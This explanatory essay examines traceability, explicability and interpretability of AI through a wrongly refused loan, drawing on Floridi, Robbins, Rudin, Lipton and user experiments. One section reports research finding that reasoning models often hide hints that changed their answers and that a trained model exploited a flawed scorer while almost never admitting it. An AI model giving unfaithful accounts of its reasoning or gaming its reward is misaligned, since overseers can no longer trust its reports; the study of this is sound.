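If the lender's system were random, a single new run with a corrected file would prove very little, and the investigator would have to compare many runs. Suppose the system refused the applicant in 90 of 100 runs with the mixed file and in 10 of 100 with the correct one. The debts clearly made a refusal more likely, but nobody could be certain that they caused this particular refusal. Recording the random numbers can sometimes make it possible to repeat a run exactly.

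Results are harder to trace when they come from an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling other agents or tools, such as a search engine or a database. A lender's agent might use one service to confirm the applicant's identity, fetch the credit file from another, have a third company's agent summarise it, and then recommend a refusal. A stranger's debts could be wrongly attributed to the applicant at any of these steps.

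An investigator would need more than the lender's own log. As *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) recounts, Singh, Cobbe and Norval argue that accountability requires inspecting the model and also following data across technical and organisational boundaries, which they call "decision provenance". Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies use shared identifiers and a common event format, so that an investigator can join their logs even when some information is missing.

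An agent's behaviour also depends on much more than its model. Azarang lists the source code, instructions, tool definitions, and settings for retrieving information and running the program, all of which can change independently. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software and AI systems and found none that by default recorded a digest covering the model version, instructions, tools and configuration together. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and running agents, 16 recorded fixed version numbers by default, which is an improvement, although a version number is only a label. The survey covers only the platforms' documented defaults, so a careful company may be able to add the missing records itself.

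A company that uses a supplier's model can't record information the supplier withholds. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that offer their own models over the internet and seven that host models. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one in the documentation. A lender that rents its model could log "version 4" every time and still be unable to prove which model ran. Agents are traceable in principle, but an investigator using the usual tools will probably find gaps.

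### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

Tracing the mix-up exposes the namesake's data as well as the applicant's, and logs accumulate financial details that could attract thieves. The usual safeguard is to limit who can read the logs and for how long. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, explains that under the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, companies should keep logs long term only if they need them for legal or regulatory purposes. Outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

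The draft also allows companies to remove the link between records and people. In the loan case, removing that link would destroy the evidence, because the mistake is a wrong link between a record and a person. The lender and the agency would do better to replace names with codes and store the key separately.

Logging also costs money and can slow a system down, so the draft proposes choosing what to log according to risk. For the loan, the cost is small. The decision record consists of a few lines and a credit file, and if the network is deterministic, the lender can store each version once and recompute any score later. Logging is a more serious problem for a robot that films all day. Choosing in advance is also difficult because, as the draft's introduction acknowledges, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An agency that had never thought about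 namesakes, for example, might not record which details it had compared.

Companies may also object that logs would reveal their models or suppliers. But traceability requires only that someone can follow the chain, such as a court or a regulator, as in the Austrian credit case. If the lender publishes a digest of its scorecard on the day the scorecard comes into use, it can later prove to a court that it has handed over the same one, without ever publishing the points. Restricting access in this way serves investigators better than applicants, who have to trust somebody else's reading of the records.

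### Traceability without explainability, and the reverse

A system can be traceable without being explainable. The investigator in the loan case traced the refusal to another person's debts without knowing how the network weighed the data. But this worked because the error was in the data. If the file had been correct and the refusal had come from an odd interaction between income and address inside the network, the trace would have led to accurate data, an approved model and a run without errors, and would not have explained the refusal.

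Whether a system can be explainable without being traceable depends on the definition. In PANELFIT's summary, the EU expert group's technical explainability requires that people can both understand and trace a decision, so an untraceable system would not qualify. If explainability only means giving an understandable account, a system can have it without being traceable. For example, a lender could print the scorecard's four numbers on the refusal letter and then delete all its records. The applicant would understand the refusal, but nobody could find out where the information about missed payments came from, or check that the numbers in the letter were the ones the lender had used.

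## Explicability and explainability: giving reasons for a result

A system is explainable if someone can account for its results in terms a given person understands. The principle of explicability also requires someone to answer for those results. Suppose the lender prints the scorecard's four numbers on the refusal letter, and the applicant replies that the debts belong to someone else. The lender blames the credit agency, the agency blames the bank that reported the payments, and the bank insists that its records are correct. The scorecard is explainable, but the principle of explicability is not met because no one answers for the refusal.

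### A fifth principle

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the AI4People group proposed the principle of explicability in 2018. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) restates it and describes its origin. They compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all, including the general principles in Version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Much of the content fitted four principles already used in medical ethics: doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence), respecting people's autonomy, and justice. But all six documents also included the need for people to understand how AI makes decisions and to hold someone accountable for them, and medical ethics had no separate principle for that.

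The documents had no common name for explicability. Two called it "transparency", one called it "intelligibility", one used the phrase "understandable and interpretable", and IEEE used both "transparency" and "accountability". The 2018 analysis listed one of the two "transparency" documents under "accountability", which suggests that these ideas are easily confused.

Floridi and Cowls use "explicability" to cover both intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" The first answer has to make sense to experts, such as engineers, and to non-experts, such as patients and business customers.

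They argue that the other four principles depend on this one. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does, and people can't sensibly hand over a decision without knowing how the system would make it. Justice requires knowing who is responsible when something goes badly wrong, and why. The loan applicant needs to know both the reason for the refusal, the entry "missed payments", and who was responsible, the agency that mixed up the files. Either can exist without the other. For example, a lender might accept full responsibility for its network and compensate everyone it wrongly refused, but still have no idea why the network refused them.

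The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted the term "explicability" in its ethics guidelines of 8 April 2019. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) lists the group's ethical principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. This is close to Floridi's list without beneficence. The group may have used the term more narrowly than Floridi, because accountability is a separate item among its practical requirements, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

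The Expert Group also concedes that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For these "black box" systems, it suggests other measures, such as traceability, auditing and clear communication about what the system can do. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. So in theory, the lender's network could satisfy the Expert Group's principle of explicability without being explainable.

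Not everyone uses "explicability" to name a principle. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) finds that French and European legal texts use the word in several senses, and the paper itself switches between "explicability" and "explainability". This may be partly due to translation, since French normally has one word, *explicabilité*, for both. IEEE also replaced one word with the other in 2019.

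### The argument for explicability

Supporters of the principle rarely set out their argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever makes a decision that seriously affects people owes them reasons for it.
2. Nobody can give the reasons for a decision without being able to explain it.
3. If a system makes the decision, explaining the decision means explaining how the system reached its result.
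4. So anyone who uses a system for such decisions must choose one whose results people can explain.

This gets as far as explainability. Accountability comes in with the word "owes", because somebody has to owe the reasons, and a program can't.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) brings together several philosophical arguments for a duty to give reasons. Vredenburgh argues that people need to be given reasons so that they can speak up for themselves, both when they plan how to get what they want under a set of rules and when they try to have a mistake corrected. Vaassen argues that without explanations, people lose some of their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar argues that AI gives some people power over others, and that such power needs democratic legitimacy even when it is used for the common good. On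 any of these views, the loan applicant has grounds to object to an unexplained decision even if the network makes fewer mistakes than any loan officer.

The opposing view is that results matter most. Buijsman compares it with a theory of criminal trials which holds that a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. By that standard, a sufficiently reliable network needs no explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, partly because the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. But if a lender owes people reasons for its decisions and its network can't supply them, the lender could equally conclude that it should not use the network.

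Buijsman also challenges the opposing view on its own terms, because an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person makes the final decision. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of an AI that was right 86% of the time and could change their minds. Their final answers were correct 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people who had no AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Trusting an AI too much can also lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI help in assessing job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

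These experiments show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would fix the problem. In several studies that Buijsman cites, showing people the most important factors, or what would have changed the result, made little or no difference to their performance. A few studies found an improvement when researchers designed the explanations to make the AI's answers easier to check. The case for explicability is therefore stronger if it relies on the applicant's claim to reasons than if it relies on better results.

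### Robbins's objection

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that a refused loan calls for an explanation but rejects the principle of explicability. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. Robbins's daughter has to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, and having to explain some actions does not mean that all children must be explicable.

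Requiring all AI to be explicable would rule out useful systems for no good reason. One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Banning it because it can't explain its conclusions could lead to deaths. Robbins goes too far in claiming that the program cannot cause harm, because operators might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one, as Robbins acknowledges in a footnote. Still, the program's accuracy clearly matters more than its ability to explain itself.

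Defenders of explicability can accept most of this. The AI4People recommendation that Robbins quotes is about systems that make "socially significant decisions", and the Expert Group's version depends on the stakes. Leslie likewise allows that a lack of explanation may be acceptable in some uses, but considers it deeply problematic where the data could contain traces of discrimination. Robbins answers that once people have specified which decisions need explaining, the principle is no longer about AI. This seems right, and the argument above already starts from decisions. A lender still has to know what this means for the systems it buys, and here Robbins is stricter than many supporters of the principle, arguing that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

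This conclusion depends on what Robbins calls a catch-22. If the network's explanation for refusing a loan were that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, a loan officer would reject it, but only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable in lending. Robbins argues that someone who knows that could write the acceptable considerations into a conventional program and would not need machine learning.

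But a lender may be sure that missed payments are a fair reason and height is not, without knowing how much missed payments should count. If they take off 80 points, the applicant scores 520 and fails. If they take off 30, the applicant scores 570 and gets the loan. Past loans are a sensible guide to the right number, and a scorecard fitted to them can still be readable. People can also recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to forbid. Robbins accepts that explanations may reveal new considerations, such as an eye colour that turns out to indicate a disease, and proposes adding these to conventional programs. That would work for one eye colour, but probably not for thousands of small interactions.

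Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the person using the system, because the purpose of the principle is to keep humans in control, and an ordinary applicant can't judge whether a certain ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal. But in the case of the mixed file, the applicant is the better judge. A loan officer who read "missed payments" would consider it an excellent reason and confirm the refusal, and only the applicant knows that it is false. Robbins mentions the ability to contest incorrect decisions in a footnote, as a separate ethical goal, but it is the main goal for this applicant.

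### Explaining the decision without the system

Buijsman describes arrangements in which a decision can be explained without explaining the system behind it, contrary to what the argument for explicability assumes. In one, a health insurer uses an AI system to score each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. An employee examines the rest without any help from the AI. Everyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it, even though nobody can explain the AI's scores.

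The lender could do the same, letting the network approve applications and sending the rest to an officer who uses the scorecard. The applicant with the mixed file would still be rejected, because the officer would see the same false debts, but "missed payments" would now be the true reason and the applicant could dispute it. The network's sorting of applications would still be opaque. If it sent people from one neighbourhood to the officer more often than people from elsewhere, those people would wait longer for their loans and nobody could tell them why.

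This solution fits Blackman's conclusion from a review of the debate in medicine. Blackman finds the arguments against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but does not think they apply to all medical AI that lacks explainability.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. If patients can reasonably take a drug because trials show that it works, perhaps loan applicants should accept a network because tests show that it predicts who will repay. Buijsman reports a similar argument about medicine by London, who holds that when causes are not well understood, putting explainability before accuracy can leave diseases undiagnosed. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* notes that some describe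 the preference for interpretable systems as a possible "lethal prejudice".

However, a doctor who prescribes lithium can give reasons for the prescription: the patient has unstable moods, and the drug helped similar people in trials. The doctor just can't explain how lithium acts on the brain. A lender in the same position would not know why people with missed payments default more often, but no applicant needs to know that. The network's opacity is worse, because the lender doesn't know which facts about the applicant led to the refusal. A closer medical comparison would be a machine that recommended lithium without indicating which symptoms it had taken into account.

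Patients can also refuse a drug, which is meant to benefit them, while the lender tests its network mainly to avoid its own losses. A good average doesn't help someone whose file is wrong. If the network is right about 95 applicants in 100, the other five still need a way to show that it was wrong about them.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies more practically that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. That preference is not itself a justification, but an accurate system is no use if doctors ignore it, as the experiment with hotel reviews suggests.

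A related objection is that people are opaque too. Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, yet it can be rational to trust those scientists. Similarly, a loan officer might sincerely write "missed payments" when the applicant's accent made the difference. Buijsman's answer is that even an imperfect explanation gives other people something to judge. If the officer regularly approves people with the same record and a different accent, the stated reason looks doubtful. This is a good reason to require explanations from both officers and networks, and to check them.

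### Three explanations of one refusal

Robbins illustrates the difference between how a decision was made and why with a technical description of a Go program, which counts simulated games before choosing the move it has visited most. The description contains nothing about what made a particular move attractive. According to Robbins, people want to know the considerations that contributed to the decision so that they can judge whether it was justified.

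For the refused loan, at least three kinds of explanation are possible:

| Kind of explanation | What the lender could tell the applicant | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The factors that counted | Income +60, missed payments −80, years at one address +40 | What would have been enough for a loan |
| The smallest change that would reverse the result | With no missed payments, the score would have been 600 | Other changes that would also have worked |
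| A general account of the model | Everyone starts at 500, the cut-off is 550, and the points come from past loans | Why this applicant failed |

Robbins has in mind a list of the factors behind a result, which would expose an improper reason such as skin colour. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have led to a different result, is more useful for challenging the result or trying again.

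Which change is smallest depends on how one measures it. An income worth 90 points instead of 60 would also have reached the cut-off, but an applicant told this might look for a second job instead of complaining about a stranger's debts. The advice about income would be more useful to someone who really had missed the payments and couldn't undo them. The lender doesn't know which kind of applicant it has, so it should probably mention both changes.

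The factors behind the neural network's decision are hard to list, but counterfactuals are easier to obtain because the lender can rerun the network on a changed file. However, Robbins warns that many inputs may have to change at once. An explanation such as "You would have got the loan with 4% more income, two fewer credit cards and eleven more months at your address" could be true and still not feel like a reason.

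A general account of the network might cover its training data, purpose, error rates and tests for bias. Robbins doesn't count this as explicability, because it doesn't give the considerations behind a particular result. According to Buijsman, it gives people grounds to protest against the use of a system as a whole, but not to challenge an individual decision. The applicant with the mixed file wouldn't learn of any missed payments from such an account.

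### How a plausible explanation can be wrong

Because engineers can't tell from a network's weights why it produced a result, they often use a post hoc explanation, an account produced after the result by a separate method. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes algorithms that do this by building an approximation of the black box, and notes the criticism that they merely provide rationalisations after the fact.

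One common method is to collect many of the network's results and fit a simpler model, such as a scorecard, to them. The engineers then read the reasons from the simpler model. This can mislead them, because two models can give the same result in nearly every case but compute it differently.

Suppose the lender's network refuses everyone from certain postcodes and accepts everyone else. Of every 100 applicants from those postcodes, 95 have low incomes, while elsewhere hardly anyone does. Engineers who fit a simple income rule would find that "refuse people with low incomes" reproduces 95% of the refusals. If they accepted that rule as the explanation, the lender would send letters that read "income too low".

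The explanation is plausible, since lenders do refuse people for that reason and most recipients would have low incomes. But it is not faithful, because it doesn't name the factor that produced the result. The engineers could discover this by changing one factor at a time. The network would still refuse the loan if they raised only the applicant's income, but would accept if they changed only the postcode. Checking the explanation against past results wouldn't reveal the difference, because low incomes and the refused postcodes almost always occurred together.

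An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none. Applicants who receive no reason may complain or ask a regulator to investigate, while those who read "income too low" will probably accept it. If the postcodes closely follow ethnic lines, the letter also hides possible ethnic discrimination, which an explanation should reveal.

A faithful explanation can also show that a result was reached for bad reasons. Robbins imagines a chess player who makes an excellent move because it makes the board look more balanced. The explanation is true and the move is good, but the explanation doesn't justify the move, and nobody should take that player's advice next time. Similarly, a faithful explanation of the postcode network would show that its reasons were unacceptable, even for applicants who would have failed to repay.

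### When a model gives its own reasons

If the lender used a language model to assess applications, it could ask the model why it had recommended a refusal and would get a fluent explanation in ordinary prose. But the model generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, and fluency is no evidence that it describes the computation behind the recommendation. The explanation is post hoc because it is generated after the recommendation, even though the same model produced both.

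Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, seem more promising. The steps come before the result and can influence it, so they are not necessarily a rationalisation, though they may still leave out something that affected the result.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one of the answers. The six types of hint included a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and metadata that contained the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged this.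 They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

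The lender could run a similar test by submitting each application twice, once with an added note from a colleague saying "I'd turn this one down". Suppose the note changed the recommendation for 100 applicants, and the model mentioned it as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints. Then 25 of the explanations would mention the note, and the other 75 would give only reasons such as income or missed payments, each of which might look reasonable.

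These percentages should not be applied directly to lending or to current models. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are also unusual, because a model can use a hint without mentioning it. A long calculation, by contrast, may be hard to complete without writing down the steps. The experiment still shows that a model can give a detailed and sensible account that omits what changed its answer. Written reasoning can help people monitor a model, but they can't assume the reasoning is complete.

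A model's account of its own reasons therefore counts as an explanation in the weak sense that a person can understand it. The lender has to test whether it is faithful. If the model cites the missed payments, the lender can remove them from the file and run the model again, several times if the results vary. If the model still recommends a refusal, the missed payments did not fully explain the original recommendation.

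The principle of explicability also requires someone to be accountable for the explanation. Robbins observes that only human beings can be held morally accountable, and this applies to explanations as well as decisions. If a lender's letter gives the wrong reason for a decision, the lender can't excuse itself by saying that the model wrote the letter.

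## Interpretability: understanding the model itself

A refusal letter can give the wrong reason because a person or program writes it separately from the calculation. A lender can avoid this by using a model that people can read directly, such as the scorecard. Some researchers call only such models interpretable. Others also apply the word to a neural network that comes with a good explanation, so two experts can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is interpretable.

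### Competing definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from the dictionary and define interpretability as the ability to explain something or put it in words a person can follow. This definition covers both models that people can understand directly and explanations added to models that they can't. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Biran and Cotton's definition, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing.

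In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model interpretable only if it needs no separate explanation. Rudin doesn't think an all-purpose definition is possible, because what people can understand depends on the field. But an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. A lender might require, for example, that an extra missed payment never raises a credit score.

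Suppose a lender uses a network that refuses people from certain postcodes, but tells them by letter that their income is too low. The letters are in understandable terms, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition doesn't require the explanation to be true. The system fails Miller's definition because the applicant misunderstands the cause of the refusal. If the lender corrected the letters, the system would meet Miller's definition, but Rudin would still not call the network interpretable.

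Zerilli (2022) treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems. In *Explainable AI*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that interpretable models are understandable from the design stage while explainable AI makes results understandable, but they drop the distinction for the rest of the survey. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

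### Lipton's three tests

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. People ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data doesn't capture everything they care about. For example, a hiring program should be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but developers can't easily express ethics as a number to maximise in training.

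Lipton divides interpretability into transparency and post hoc interpretability. Transparency is about how a model works, and it can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or its training (algorithmic transparency). Post hoc interpretability is about what else people can learn from the model, for instance from a written explanation or a list of similar past cases.

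A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every step to the result in a reasonable time. The scorecard is simulatable because it only requires a short sum, 500 + 60 − 80 + 40 = 520. The network is too large for this. If it has a million weights, for example, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than eleven days of nonstop work to process a single application.

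A model is decomposable if every input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The scorecard meets this definition, but the points for each item depend on which other items it includes. Lipton notes that a model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, if the lender added an item for total debt, the points for missed payments might change from −80 to −50, because people who miss payments often have large debts. The network's inputs are as meaningful as the scorecard's, but most of its internal units probably don't correspond to anything a loan officer could name.

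Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a unique solution. If the lender fitted its scorecard with logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, anyone who repeated the training on the same data would get the same weights. The network has no such guarantee. Two training runs with different random starting weights could produce networks that are equally accurate overall but disagree about this applicant.

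Lipton adds that human beings pass none of these tests. At best, people are interpretable post hoc, through the reasons they give afterwards.

Lipton treats transparency as a part of interpretability. IEEE does the opposite, including interpretability among the concepts that transparency "also addresses". Long and colleagues list interpretability under transparency too, next to traceability and communication, and remark that a system can be transparent but not interpretable. In Lipton's scheme that would be close to a contradiction, because a transparent model is already interpretable in one sense. However, a network with a useful post hoc explanation is interpretable but not transparent in his scheme.

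### A scorecard with 5,000 items

If the lender buys more data and fits a scorecard with 5,000 items, each score is still a plain sum. But at two seconds per item, checking one score takes nearly three hours, and nobody can keep the whole scorecard in mind.

The items also overlap. One missed payment might subtract 30 points under "late in the past year", 25 under "late on a credit card" and 45 under "more than 60 days late", while the same card adds 20 points under "uses credit regularly". The total effect is still −80, but that figure isn't on any line, and an applicant who found only the −25 would underestimate the damage. Many of the other items might be ratios or combinations that nobody can put into words, in which case the scorecard isn't decomposable either.

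| Test | Scorecard with three items | Neural network | Scorecard with 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, in seconds | No | No, it takes hours |
| Decomposability | Yes | Inputs only | Only if every item has a plain meaning |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes, with logistic regression | No | Yes, if no items duplicate each other |

Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable merely because of their form. A large model of any of these types may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with three inputs and two internal units, for instance, has eleven parameters, and a person with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes.

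Later surveys use the same three terms but change what they mean. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as levels, so that a simulatable model automatically passes the other two tests. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a scorecard with items called "factor 1", "factor 2" and "factor 3" is easy to calculate even though nobody would know what the points were for. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies algorithmic transparency to how a model produces its output, whereas Lipton applies it to how training produces the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does much the same, describing a process from input to output that is open to scrutiny. Taken literally, that description would fit even the network, in Leslie's purely formal sense of transparency.

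### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, organisations should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. A black box is a model that is secret or too complicated to understand. A separate explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, a lender, for example, could discard the black box and use the explanation. If the explanations are right for 90% of loan applicants, an applicant can't tell whether theirs is among the 10% that are wrong.

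An interpretable model also makes it easier to account for facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't realize this. Or suppose the loan applicant starts a better job next month. Unlike a refusal from the network, the scorecard shows the loan officer that the applicant is 30 points short and that the present income is worth 60, which helps the officer judge whether the new job would be enough.

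Rudin also raises the problem of typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a three-item scorecard. But this is really an argument for using few inputs, and it would also count against the 5,000-item scorecard.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as age or income. On data from Broward County, Florida, an algorithm found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules are also easy to criticise, because anyone can see that they treat young men and young women differently.

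The evidence closest to the loan case comes from a 2018 challenge set by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would default and then explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes performed no better on these data than interpretable models, and that an interpretable model won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin helped build that model, so she is not neutral, but the result is still evidence against the assumption that lenders need black boxes.

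Rudin's explanation is that a limited set of data often fits many different models almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The search can be formulated as finding the model with the lowest value of

share of past cases classified wrongly + λ × size of the model

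where λ is the amount of accuracy one would give up to make the model one item smaller. With λ = 0.01, a scorecard with four items and 12% errors gets 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. One with ten items and 9% errors gets 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, so the smaller scorecard wins despite its extra errors. Problems of this kind are hard to compute, although Rudin's algorithm found the three rules for Broward County in under a minute.

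Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule looks more practical, because lenders would at least have to try interpretable models, and the regulator would not have to find a better model for them.

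### Accuracy, trade secrets and Krishnan's doubt

The case for interpretable models is weaker when the input isn't a table. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples of heads and feathers, and it is about as accurate as an ordinary network. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an interpretable model could read applicants' letters as well as a language model does.

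Where interpretability does reduce accuracy, the lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Lipton warns that a demand for transparency may just be a concession to institutional prejudice against new methods, and that winning doctors' trust with simple models could delay better health care. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* suggests that the charge of "lethal prejudice" might apply equally to a preference for accurate black boxes. Suppose the network misjudges 50 applicants in 1,000. If the scorecard misjudges 52, the two extra mistakes seem worth accepting so that everyone can see how they lost points. If it misjudges 150, the lender would need a much better reason to use it.

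Trade secrets are a harder problem. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it, but a company that charges for every prediction could lose its income if customers could calculate the predictions themselves. Rudin thinks only policy can solve this, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. A lender that makes its money from interest has less to lose. It can keep its scorecard secret from applicants and still have a model that its staff and a regulator can understand.

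Companies also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That is a high standard to meet, because borrowers can improve some inputs without becoming more able to repay. Lipton points out that they can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and spending the same as before. The lender could drop such inputs, but its model might become less accurate.

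Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that the word "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, which people can often achieve in other ways. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of a result from its justification. Tracing the path through a network may show what caused a result without justifying it, much as describing one's neurons firing would not justify what one said.

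Much of this fits the loan case. A regulator can look for discrimination by comparing refusal rates across thousands of applications, and an investigator can find the mixed file from the records, without either having to understand the network. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similarly practical view of medicine, treating opacity as a problem if it undermines a model's ability to work in new settings or the decisions clinicians make with it.

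Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every form of discrimination in lending in advance, so tests alone can't rule it out. People don't need interpretability for sorting post by postcode, where mistakes are minor, or for avoiding aircraft collisions, where long experience has shown that the systems work.

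An example Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues shows how testing can miss a serious problem. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate for past patients, because doctors had treated those with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept patients with asthma alive. Testing the model on more past patients would only have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who read "asthma lowers risk" in the model itself would probably have been alarmed.

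Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest when people know what they are worried about and can test for it, and weaker when they hope to discover problems they haven't thought of. Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan as saying the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

### What people do with a clear model

Experiments can test whether people make better decisions with a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four such experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. The participants, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while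 for others the model was a black box. Everyone received the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price. Those who saw the clear model with two features guessed its predictions most accurately, so it was the most simulatable in practice. But they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the black box with eight features. On average, everyone would have estimated prices more accurately by accepting the model's prediction.

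The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because of the points it gave for bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's numbers corrected this mistake less than those who saw a black box. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, the difference disappeared. The participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, which may have led them to notice the odd apartment. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people in the earlier experiments. To test this, they showed some of the 800 people in the fourth experiment a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with the clear model again did worse when there was no warning,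 but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

These results cover only lay people, one type of model and a few unusual apartments, so an experienced loan officer might behave differently. But an officer might still check the addition without asking who missed the payments. If so, the lender could have officers assess the file before they see the score, or flag files with mismatched address histories.

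Clear models can still be useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the apartment with three bathrooms by reading the model's numbers and working out where it would go wrong, so the people who benefit most from an interpretable model may be those who test it before anyone uses it. The results also support Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to check claims of interpretability with real people and, where possible, real tasks. Counting a model's features is easier, but in these experiments a low count did not lead to better decisions.

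### Looking inside a trained network

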